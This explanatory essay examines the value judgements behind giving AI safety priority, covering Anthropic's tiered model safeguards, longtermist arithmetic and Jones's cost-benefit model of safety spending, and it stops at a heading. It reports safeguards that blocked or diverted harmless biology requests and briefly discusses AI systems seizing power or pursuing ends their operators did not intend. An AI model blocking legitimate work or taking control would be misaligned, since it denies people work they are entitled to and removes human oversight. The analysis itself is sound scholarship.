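# The value judgements behind putting AI safety first

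## What does it mean to put AI safety first?

AI safety is work to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It includes technical research, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, as well as testing, regulation and decisions about when to release a system and to whom. Almost everyone thinks this work has some value, but putting it first means giving safety priority when it conflicts with another goal, such as a more capable model, wider access or faster economic growth, at least until the sacrifice becomes too great.

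Putting AI safety first always means giving something up. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, publicly argues for slower development. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that nobody can bring the risks to zero, and he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". How much to give up for a given reduction in danger depends partly on how the world works and partly on what matters.

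### The broad sense and the narrow sense

People use "AI safety" to mean different kinds of work. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a simple definition: a research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. This includes biased decisions, leaks of private data, misinformation and lost livelihoods, as well as bioterrorism and systems that escape human control. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would probably agree with this definition if asked, even though these researchers often speak and act as though the field were about catastrophes from future systems.

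In the broad sense, AI safety deals with all serious harms from AI. In the narrow sense, it deals with catastrophe and with loss of control, where AI systems pursue ends their operators did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop them. The worst of these outcomes are existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) lists the categories that AI companies and draft regulations commonly use. The list includes help with biological and nuclear weapons. It also includes discrimination, privacy and false information, which belong to AI safety only in the broad sense.

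Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a discipline's boundaries influence its research priorities and determine whom politicians listen to as experts. How broadly AI safety is defined also affects what putting it first means in practice. A funder who puts broad AI safety first might pay for an audit of the software that a welfare office uses to detect fraud, while one who puts narrow AI safety first would probably reject the same application. Part of the long quarrel between "AI ethics" and "AI safety" is about such refusals.

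### Where safety costs something and where it pays

Three goals compete with safety most often. Capability is what AI systems can do. Access is who can use them, and on what terms. Economic benefit is the income, growth and useful inventions AI systems bring.

Budgets are the most obvious source of conflict. A company that uses computing time to test a finished model cannot use that time to train the next one, and a public research fund faces the same choice with its grants. Launch dates are another source of conflict. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief could copy to run the model) and to improve its alignment (how well its behavior matches what its developers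 intend). Amodei considered this a large sacrifice, since the leading US companies are seldom more than a few months apart. He also promised that when a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using it for research on making later models more capable.

Delay also harms people, as Amodei acknowledges. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from two months earlier, Amodei (2026) called for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention could keep up, but he also recalled that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Supporters of accelerationism, the position that AI development should go faster because delay does more harm than it prevents, consider losses like that one decisive.

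On many other decisions, the goals lead to the same choice. Customers want a system that does what they ask and does not embarrass them. Laukkonen and colleagues report that the share of harmful requests that models reject has risen from almost zero in the first large language models to more than 97 per cent, and that models now follow instructions more reliably. They say such successes have helped AI to spread. Amodei describes a similar effect in hiring, a "Race to the Top" in which recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. He is describing his own firm's strategy and gives no figures, though the mechanism is believable. He also admits that the effect is strongest for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

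Profitable safety measures need no special moral argument, because a firm that cared only about profit would adopt them. How a firm ranks its goals matters for the other measures, and there may be many of these. For example, a business that buys a coding assistant gains very little from a safeguard against engineered pandemics, because almost all the people it protects have no part in the sale.

### One model, two kinds of access

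A November 2026 release shows the conflict over access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products built on the same model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for it through a verification programme. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, the reason is that people could misuse the model's abilities to carry out far-reaching cyberattacks or build biological weapons. When a safeguard flags a question to Fable, an older, weaker model usually answers instead.

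This makes little difference to most people. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic gives Fable 5.2 a score of 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 a score of 75.3. The burden falls on a minority, and it was heavier at first. When Anthropic launched the first such pair in June 2026, it limited access rather than delay the launch. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that the company had set the safeguards conservatively in order to release the model "both safely and quickly". The safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and they came into play in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

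The safeguards disrupted biology most. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company at first diverted almost all biology questions, and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. Biology is hard to police because the same knowledge can heal or harm; a laboratory has to grow the pathogen to develop a live vaccine, for example. Anthropic had found in its own tests that the model could give a would-be weapon maker "significant uplift". In August the company rewrote the rules and cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85 per cent. *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 is 55 per cent less likely than its predecessor to block a safe request, but it still blocks most questions about research biology.

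Whether all this counts as a restriction depends on the comparison. Fable 5.2 gives a biologist less than a release with no safeguards would, but it gives everybody more than no public release at all, and Anthropic says it can offer the model to all users because of the safeguards. By default, people who use Fable must also let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, so a measure against catastrophe (narrow AI safety) reduces users' privacy, which AI safety in the broad sense includes protecting.

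### Facts and values in one decision

Two people may disagree about Fable's biology safeguards because they hold different empirical premises, which are claims about how the world is or will be. For example, they may differ over how many attackers the safeguards would stop or how much legitimate research they would slow. Even if they agree on every such figure, they may hold different normative premises, which are claims about what is good, right or fair. They may differ over how many delayed treatments are worth accepting to avert one attack, and over whether a private company should decide. Evidence about the world cannot settle these normative questions alone.

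A hypothetical foundation has $10 million and two grant applications. Grant A would lower the chance that everyone dies in an AI catastrophe by one in ten million. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 800 lives in expectation (8 billion divided by 10 million). Grant B would save 2,000 lives for certain.

If only people now living count, grant B wins by 2,000 to 800. Now suppose that for each living person 100 more will live later, provided humanity survives, and that their lives count equally. Grant A then protects 101 people for every one it protected before, so its total rises to 80,800, far above B's 2,000. Both counts are compatible with the same forecast of future births, and they differ only in whether future people count. Even 1.5 future people for each living one would bring A level with B.

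A change in the facts can also reverse the ranking. If grant A cut the risk by three in ten million, it would save 2,400 living people in expectation and beat B even without counting future people. We can therefore infer little about someone's values from their preference for A until we know what they believe about the risk.

At least seven normative premises bear on choices of this kind.

1. Whose interests count? On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, which in its simplest form means people who exist already. On an impersonal view, good lives add value to the world even if the people who live them would otherwise never have existed. The first view leads to grant B and the second to grant A.

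2. How bad is extinction, beyond the deaths? Missing generations are one possible answer. Another is the end of sciences, arts and institutions that people alive today care about, a loss that no headcount records. Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority (in its strong version, the most important feature of our choices today), gives great weight to what extinction would cut off.

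3. How much do later benefits count against sooner ones? Economists express this through a discount rate, the yearly rate at which later benefits and harms receive less weight. If each future life in the example had 1 per cent of the weight of a present one, grant A's total would fall to 1,600 and B would win again.

4. What should we do about small chances of huge harm? Grant A will almost certainly make no difference to anyone. Someone who multiplies probabilities by outcomes treats 800 expected lives like 800 lives, while others will not let so small a probability guide them. The precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protective action against serious harm before the evidence is conclusive, leans towards A when the evidence for the danger is incomplete.

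5. When may one party impose a risk on others? The two grants only remove dangers, but a company that trains a hazardous model creates one for people who never agreed to it. Under contractualism, an act is wrong if it cannot be justified to each person it affects, and a large total benefit may not be justification enough.

6. What distribution is fair? If grant B's 2,000 people are among the poorest in the world, prioritarianism strengthens the case for it, since on that view a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. The same thought applies to access, when a safeguard keeps a useful tool from people with few alternatives.

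7. Who may decide? A person could be sure of the first six answers and still doubt that a foundation or a company's board has the standing to act on them for everybody. Few people are that sure. Moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral view is correct and not about the facts, leads some funders to worldview diversification: they divide a budget among several sets of values and assumptions instead of giving it all to the one that currently looks best.

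Comparing either grant with ordinary public spending requires the value of a statistical life. This is the sum a society will pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. Counting only people alive now, grant A costs $12,500 per expected life saved and grant B costs $5,000.

### Could safety work add to the danger?

All of these calculations assume that grant A lowers the risk. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne construct an argument that it might raise it. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk cannot prevent the fall and will only let her climb higher first, so it is kinder to refuse it and let her fall from a height where she will break a few bones but avoid worse injuries.

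The version of the argument for AI has four premises. The first is that a safety failure, meaning an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, will happen at some point. The second is that the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be. The third is that safety measures postpone the first failure, so we should expect AI to be more powerful when it happens. The fourth is that nobody should do what they expect to make things worse. Only the fourth is mainly normative. The argument does not count against sterilising scalpels, because clean scalpels do not become more dangerous over time.

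Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise because safety might improve faster than the danger grows, so that failure never comes. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety demands ever finer control, like hitting a smaller and smaller bullseye, while causing damage takes no such precision. They add that even if protective and harmful powers were evenly matched, chance would eventually favour harm.

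A second reply is mitigation, which means softening the fall, as a net would, instead of preventing it. The paper argues that the same obstacles apply and that some damage, such as deaths, cannot be repaired. It allows that handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall both less likely and less severe, might be a good idea even though the climber would get higher.

The holist looks beyond the first failure. A serious accident may teach lessons that a minor one would not, or the benefits of AI may outweigh even a final catastrophe. Or the catastrophe may be coming anyway, and safety work can save people in the meantime. The authors illustrate the last idea with a terrorist who will attack a village of 2,000, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, when only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger but reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. The authors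 reply to the holists that the climber's problem recurs on every later climb, that the promised benefits are speculative, and that nobody can be certain of the final disaster. They add that AI that looks safe may attract more money and so bring the disaster sooner.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Someone who believes that safety research could cut the chance of ever having such a failure from, say, 50 per cent to 40 has already rejected that premise, and the obstacles show that perfect safety is hard to reach, not that disaster is certain. The paper grants that its answers may rest on empirical assumptions that need further study. The argument is also stronger against some measures than others. It counts against work that clears the way for more powerful systems but hardly applies to limits on how powerful systems become, and the paper lists bans on certain AI research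 and restrictions on hardware among the argument's possible consequences. Someone convinced by it could still put preventing catastrophe first, but would spend the money on limiting capability.

The worry about money is harder to dismiss, because Laukkonen and colleagues give evidence that safer models have helped AI to spread. If grant A's research mainly made a dangerous system look fit for release, it could raise the chance of everyone's death by one in ten million instead of lowering it. The foundation's $10 million grant would then result in the loss of 800 expected lives if we count only people alive today, or 80,800 if we also count future people.

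## Does the case rest on the value of the distant future?

In the example of the two grants, the losing grant won easily once future people were counted. The best-known argument for preferring safety to speed also counts future people, but on a far larger scale. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) asked what a total utilitarian should want from new technology. Total utilitarians add up the well-being of everyone who ever lives and favour whatever makes the total largest. They hold the impersonal view, and they give a life lived a million years from now the same weight as a life today.

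### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom begins with a case for haste. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10 trillion stars, and supposes that an advanced civilisation could support 10 billion people around each. Every second of delay in settling them then means the loss of more than ten trillion possible lives, and far more if computers could run conscious minds. A total utilitarian who considered only this argument would want technology to advance as fast as possible.

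An existential catastrophe could prevent humanity from ever settling the stars, which would be a far greater loss than settling them late. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last for years or decades. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

He gives the result without the working, which is short. Suppose the good future would last a billion years and produce the same value in each of them, and that humanity has a probability p of reaching it. A delay of D years shortens that future by D, while the extra safety raises p by 0.01. The two effects cancel when

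(p + 0.01) × (1 billion − D) = p × 1 billion,

which gives D = 10 million ÷ (p + 0.01). If humanity already has a 99 per cent chance of success, D is exactly 10 million years. If the chance is 50 per cent, D is 19.6 million. The number of stars drops out, because it multiplies both sides equally, so the result depends only on how long the future lasts.

Very small reductions in existential risk would justify shorter delays. When survival is otherwise likely, a ten-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by about one in 100 million. Even if Anthropic's six-week training delay pushed back the entire future by six weeks, it would need to lower the risk by only about one in nine billion. Bostrom reduces the utilitarian's task to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

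This argument supports AI safety only in the narrow sense, since a fairer hiring tool matters very little compared with the value of the distant future. It also supports a pause only if the pause lowers the total risk from all sources. If slower AI development left humanity exposed for longer to pandemics that better AI would have stopped, a utilitarian would have to count that risk too.

### Killing 99 per cent and killing everyone

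In 1984, Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the second war would kill only 80 million more people than the first. Parfit still thought the second would be many times worse, because nobody would be left to rebuild and no later generations would exist. David Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of longtermism, retells the comparison in *High risk, low reward*.

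A later example involves no killing. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) imagines that we could all live for a thousand years, but only if we had no children. Everyone chooses this, and history ends when they die. Nobody has lost anything they wanted, yet Parfit believes the outcome would probably be "very much worse" than one with future people, given what our successors could achieve over the next million or billion years.

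This judgement matters a great deal for a safety budget. A 10 per cent chance of an AI accident that kills 80 million people and a 0.1 per cent chance of one that kills all 8 billion both amount to 8 million expected deaths. Someone who counts only deaths should pay the same to prevent either, while someone who agrees with Parfit should pay much more to prevent the second.

### Strong longtermism and its arithmetic

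In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) turn these ideas into a general claim about the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society spends its money. They argue that, in these decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They use "the far future" to mean roughly everything more than a century away.

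They use malaria nets as the benchmark. Nets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. Their main estimate of the number of future lives is 10²⁴, their low estimate is 10¹⁸, and their restricted estimate is 10¹⁴, which equals 10 billion lives per century for a million years. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction in the coming century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1 per cent of such catastrophes. The $1 billion then lowers the risk by one in 100,000, and each $100 lowers it by one in a trillion. They make similar estimates for pandemics and asteroids.

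| Lives saved per $100 (malaria nets: 0.025) | Main estimate | Low estimate | Restricted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |

Only AI safety beats the nets in every column, but it has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there are no hard data on what AI safety work achieves. If the risk were 0.001 per cent and $1 billion removed only 0.001 per cent of it, $100 would save 0.001 lives on the restricted estimate, and the nets would win. They find that combination unreasonable but accept that this is contentious. Longtermists often name AI as the leading existential risk, so doubts about that risk also weaken the case for longtermism, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out.

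### Can extinction be bad if it is bad for nobody?

On a strict person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone. People who never exist are not deprived of anything, so extinction would be bad only for the people it killed. Nor would it be a loss if, as in Parfit's example, people lived for a thousand years and had no children.

Parfit answers with the case of a woman deciding when to have a child. If she conceives now, her child will have a good life but die at forty. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait, yet conceiving now would not be worse for the first child, who would otherwise never have existed. The same is true of whole populations, because a large policy changes who meets whom and therefore who is born. A cheap energy policy that causes deadly floods centuries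 later might not be worse for any of its victims, since a different policy would have produced different people. If the policy is still wrong, then an act can be wrong without being worse for anyone, and the strict view is false.

Longtermists need to refute more than that. Clare will have one child either way, so her case shows only that it matters how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be. Whether it is better for more people to exist is a separate question, and Parfit says that cases with different numbers of people are the hardest. Someone can consistently believe that we have no duty to have descendants but should leave a decent climate to any we do have.

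Greaves and MacAskill have a better reply for AI. Some AI catastrophes would leave the world populated. A dictator might use advanced AI to entrench his rule for as long as civilisation lasts, or an AI system might take power and run a huge society for its own ends. Many people or other conscious beings would live in either future, and safety work would affect how well they lived. Anyone who thinks Clare should wait has reason to care about that. The reply does not help with plain extinction, though, and it fails against the strictest views, on which we cannot compare outcomes that contain different people.

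Greaves and MacAskill also address people who reject utilitarianism, arguing that most moral views require us to choose something close to the best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is modest and no serious moral prohibition applies. *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views* (Heikkinen, 2022) challenges the claim that their case has such wide support. On anti-aggregative views, tiny benefits to many people do not add up to a reason to abandon someone with a great deal to lose. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War also made only a tiny difference to any other person, and may still have had a duty to fight. They concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people, which a funder who moves money from malaria nets to AI safety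 might be doing.

### What one per cent a year does

Greaves and MacAskill describe a zero rate of pure time preference as nearly essential to their argument. Pure time preference means giving a benefit less weight because it comes later, rather than because it might not come at all.

Discounting the future greatly shortens the delay Bostrom's argument can justify. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, postponing the whole future by one year removes about 1 per cent of its value, however large or long it is. Someone who is otherwise nearly certain of humanity's survival should then accept a delay of about one year, rather than the 10 million years in Bostrom's calculation, to raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. Bostrom says his conclusion can hold with some discounting, but the rate would have to be tiny.

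The usual objection to discounting future lives is that when people live is no better a reason to care less about them than where they live. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a waste dump that would kill 20,000 people in 500 years would count for about 130 deaths today, and hardly anyone would defend that to the people it would kill. Greaves and MacAskill report near-consensus among moral philosophers that the rate should be zero, but in a survey they cite, only 38 per cent of economists who specialise in discounting agreed. Some philosophers suggest instead that we may favour our contemporaries somewhat, as we favour our families. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that this would justify enough discounting to defeat longtermism.

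### Very small chances

Suppose a charity can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (a billion billion). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, but it will almost certainly save nobody, and the 1,000 will die. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it always prefers such gambles once the prize is big enough. Greaves and MacAskill, who give this example, consider fanaticism one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

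Their defence draws on work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who consider a person with a large, certain benefit. The person is repeatedly offered a much larger but slightly less likely benefit in exchange for the current one. Accepting every offer leads to the wild gamble. To avoid it, the person must at some point refuse a slight drop in probability, however much larger the prize becomes. Beckstead and Thomas show that such caution also has strange consequences, including extreme aversion to risk.

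Greaves and MacAskill add that the chances are not so small. They note that people wear helmets against a one-in-a-million risk of death, roughly the risk of cycling 35 miles, and they estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would have a one-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe. This defence works better for governments than for private donors, since on the same figures someone who gives $10,000 has a one-in-ten-billion chance of making the difference.

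The helmet comparison also leaves out a second small probability. Unlikely but enormous scenarios dominate estimates of the size of the future. For example, a 0.01 per cent chance that humanity fills the Milky Way adds at least 10³² expected lives. Someone who refuses to let such scenarios dominate can use the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ instead. On Greaves and MacAskill's numbers, the case for AI safety still succeeds with that estimate, but the pandemic and asteroid cases do not.

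### If the danger never ends

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts nearly all of the longtermist's premises. He counts future people in full, applies no pure time preference and multiplies probabilities by outcomes. He disputes how Bostrom calculates the value of surviving existential risk. Bostrom assumes that a billion good years will follow if humanity survives the present danger. If every later century brings dangers of its own, surviving this one is worth much less.

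In Thorstad's simplest model, every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction, say 20 per cent. Humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, a 64 per cent chance of surviving the next as well, then 51 per cent, and so on. These chances add up to 4, so the expected future is worth four centuries. If this century's risk falls to 19 per cent and the others stay the same, each chance rises by one eightieth of its value, and the sum becomes 4.05. The one-point reduction is therefore worth a twentieth of a century, or five years. Bostrom's version gave 10 million years, two million times as much.

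In general, the gain is the reduction in risk divided by the risk per century. Perhaps surprisingly, pessimism about the future therefore lowers the value of reducing risk now. The result changes greatly if the danger eventually passes, as these calculations from Thorstad's formulas show.

| Extinction risk | Value of removing one percentage point this century, in years at the present century's value |
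|---|---|
| This century only, followed by a safe billion years | 10 million |
| 20 per cent in every century | 5 |
| 1 per cent in every century | 100 |
| 20 per cent for 2 centuries, then 0.01 per cent | 8,000 |
| 20 per cent for 10 centuries, then 0.01 per cent | 1,350 |
| 20 per cent for 50 centuries, then 0.01 per cent | 5 |

The correction also cuts Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate for AI safety. With 10 billion lives per century and a constant 20 per cent risk, $100 saves 0.05 lives instead of 100 lives. This is still twice what the nets achieve, but it is not astronomical.

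In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) adds that reductions in risk that look small can actually be huge. Bostrom once claimed that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives, if 10¹⁶ people could live over the next billion years. But to have even that small a chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to keep its risk below about two in a million in every century, which no single generation controls.

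Thorstad also questions the number of future people. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, 20 to 30 billion people are still to be born, far fewer than 10²⁴. Even with that smaller number, and no other risks, grant A would save between 2,800 and 3,800 lives in expectation, compared with B's 2,000, so the choice between the two grants would not change.

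Longtermists usually reply that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. Thorstad finds three reasons for expecting this unconvincing: growing wisdom, greater wealth to spend on safety, and settlement of other planets. Settling Mars, for example, would protect us from an asteroid but probably not from a hostile superintelligence. He sets aside a fourth reason, that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. That is a serious gap for anyone deciding about AI, because many longtermists hope that a safely built AI will do this.

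The longtermist also doesn't need to be confident that risk will fall. If risk drops to 0.01 per cent right after this century, reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about 10,000 years. Someone who thinks that drop has only a one in ten chance of happening should still value the reduction at about 1,000 years. *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a related reply, quoting Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely. I found no comparable argument for Bostrom's full 10 million years, which requires later risk to fall to about one in ten million per century.

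### Would AI successors be a loss?

All these calculations assume that almost all the value of the future disappears if AI systems permanently take control from humans. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) treats this as a separate premise that is open to question. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who finds total utilitarianism attractive, questions it.

AI systems that replaced us would probably build a civilisation, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave none behind. If those systems were conscious, or had preferences of the kind that matter morally, a total utilitarian would have to count their lives like any others. Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of future "human" lives likewise include non-biological descendants with a comparable moral status.

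Alignment would then raise the total only if it led to more good lives or better ones. Aligned systems might be more likely to be conscious, but Barnett sees little reason to expect this. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, and many theories explain it through kinds of information processing that aligned and unaligned systems could share. Aligned systems might also fill the universe with happy beings because some humans want that. Barnett answers that few humans do, that people spend most of their money on themselves and their families, and that systems trained on human writing might absorb as much concern for others as we have. He concludes that a total utilitarian has no clear reason to favour alignment. He still supports it for the sake of people alive now, though he is much less willing to accept delay.

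*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) cites a passage in which Bostrom considers a more brutal version of the problem. If pleasure were the only good, a superintelligence that acted on this truth would turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which would not be human brains.

One reply to Barnett is that most value may come from agents who set out to create good lives, because deliberate effort can produce far more value than an economy produces as a by-product. Some humans have this aim, and we know much less about what an unaligned system would want. If there are a million possible sets of values, and humanity gives equal weight to a thousand of them, including yours, then your values get a thousandth of the influence in a human future. They get a millionth on average under an unaligned system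 with values drawn at random. Barnett objects that our great-grandchildren's values are also unknown, and that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. His critics answer that we still share much more with future humans than with an AI system of unknown character.

Another reply is that humans who remain in control can hand the future to AI systems later if those systems turn out to deserve it, whereas humans who have lost control cannot take it back. Barnett thinks this assumes that humanity would choose well, and he points out that people die while it decides. Those deaths matter little to a total utilitarian, however. By Bostrom's arithmetic, even a small chance of learning something that improved the long-run future by 1 per cent would justify years of waiting. Barnett's argument shows that losing human control does not automatically mean losing almost everything of value, but uncertainty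 about what would replace us seems to me a reason to find out before making the change irreversible.

### What the case for safety needs

Even without any of these premises about the distant future, one percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths among people now alive. The case for preventing them requires only that the danger is real, that the proposed measure reduces it, and that its costs do not exceed its benefits, as judged by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Bostrom made a similar point in 2003. For someone who cares only about existing people, and expects none of them to live to see space colonized, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the 6 billion people then living. He called preventing it "a very important but not completely dominating concern", comparable to fighting poverty, hunger and disease. If some of those people might live long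 enough to benefit from advanced technology, the speed of development matters too. Bostrom returned to this conflict between speed and safety in 2026.

The much stronger claim that safety should take priority over speed, almost whatever the sacrifice, depends on the value of the distant future. It holds only if future lives count in full, with almost no discount for time, and small probabilities carry their full weight. Risk must also fall and stay low after the present danger, and a future under human guidance must be better than the one that would replace it. Longtermists can relax some of these conditions for particular cases, as Greaves and MacAskill do when they argue that an AI dictatorship would harm people who will exist anyway.

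Even strong longtermism leaves open how much to spend. Greaves and MacAskill are unsure whether it would still hold if the world already devoted 10 per cent of its income to the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish the minimal version that the standard arguments support from a more expansive one, but reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible. A person who accepts only the modest premises could support a one-year pause that cut extinction risk by a percentage point but oppose a century-long pause, while Bostrom's total utilitarian would accept both.

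## How much safety would ordinary cost-benefit analysis buy?

Governments decide every year how much to spend on preventing deaths from road accidents, dangerous jobs and dirty air. Those in the United States usually rely on cost-benefit analysis, which means valuing a measure's benefits in money and comparing the total with its costs. Economists have begun to apply this method to AI safety in the narrow sense.

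### What a small risk is worth

The method starts from the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life for this group is $10 million. This figure only measures how people trade money against small risks, and doesn't imply that any of them would agree to die for that sum.

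In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley describe how economists estimate the value of a statistical life. Economists ask people directly what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or look at what people pay for smoke alarms and bicycle helmets and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. US agencies have had to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations since President Reagan ordered it in 1981, according to OPB's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026).

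### Sixteen per cent of national income

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied this reasoning to extinction. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's US output per head, which is about $85,000, but spending it would protect all the years a person has left, perhaps 40. If the catastrophe could come at some point in the next two decades, the sum works out at about 5 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of a country's yearly output) each year. This is the value of removing the whole risk, so the right budget also depends on how much of the risk money can remove.

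Jones took the idea from Covid-19. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent, and Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP to limit the deaths, mostly by cutting back on economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. Jones treats the comparison cautiously because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4 per cent was the right amount.

His model makes the reasoning more exact. A typical American divides income between consumption and safety for some years, after which the catastrophe either happens or does not. In the baseline case:

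- The risk is 1 per cent if nobody spends anything, and it arrives after ten years.
- Money can remove at most half of the risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half, taking the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent.
- The rest of a person's life is worth 180 times a year's consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). Ten years of ageing and a discount rate of 1 per cent a year reduce this to about 120 times.
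- Future generations count for nothing.

People should go on spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption. Jones writes this condition as

s ÷ (1 − s) = E × R × V,

where s is the share of income spent on safety, E is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, R is the risk that remains, and V is the value of life relative to a year's consumption. With values he considers low, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, and the best budget is about 1.8 per cent of GDP. The full model, in which E changes with spending, gives 15.8 per cent of GDP in each of the ten years. Even that lowers the risk only to 0.67 per cent.

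The next table shows how the best budget changes when Jones alters one input at a time.

| Input (baseline value) | Best share of GDP with a lower value | Best share of GDP with a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without any spending (1%) | 8.3% (if 0.5%) | 23.2% (if 2%) |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (50%) | 5.9% (if 20%) | 20.8% (if 80%) |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes (50%) | 7.2% (if 20%) | 12.5% (if 80%) |
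| Value of a life ($10 million) | 8.3% (if $5 million) | 20.2% (if $15 million) |
| Years until the risk arrives (10) | 16.9% (if 5) | 10.2% (if 20) |

The best budget can shrink when safety work becomes very effective, because a smaller sum then achieves most of what spending can achieve. This is why the third row falls below the baseline at both ends. Adding as many future people as are alive today raises the best share to 29.5 per cent.

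The best safety budget can be zero even when the risk is well above zero. If the risk is small, or spending does little to reduce it, even the first dollar of safety is worth less than the consumption it replaces. Under Jones's rough test, the budget should be zero if the effectiveness of spending, multiplied by the value of removing all the removable risk, is below 1. The result is 3 in the baseline, but it would be 0.6 if any one of the risk, the removable share or the effectiveness were five times smaller.

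With the other inputs at their baseline values, the exact solution to his equation puts the cut-off at a risk of about 0.24 per cent. At a risk of 0.3 per cent, the mortality rate of Covid-19, the equation gives a budget of less than 3 per cent of GDP. That is below the 4 per cent Americans gave up in the pandemic, so the Covid comparison and the model support each other less than they first seem to.

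Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including a risk anywhere from 0 to 2 per cent. The best budget averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent. When he let the risk go as high as 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent of GDP and the share of runs with a best budget of zero fell to 13 per cent. In a talk in August 2025, Jones made the far more modest claim that it is easy to justify spending a third of 1 per cent of GDP, or about $100 billion.

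### A budget voters might accept

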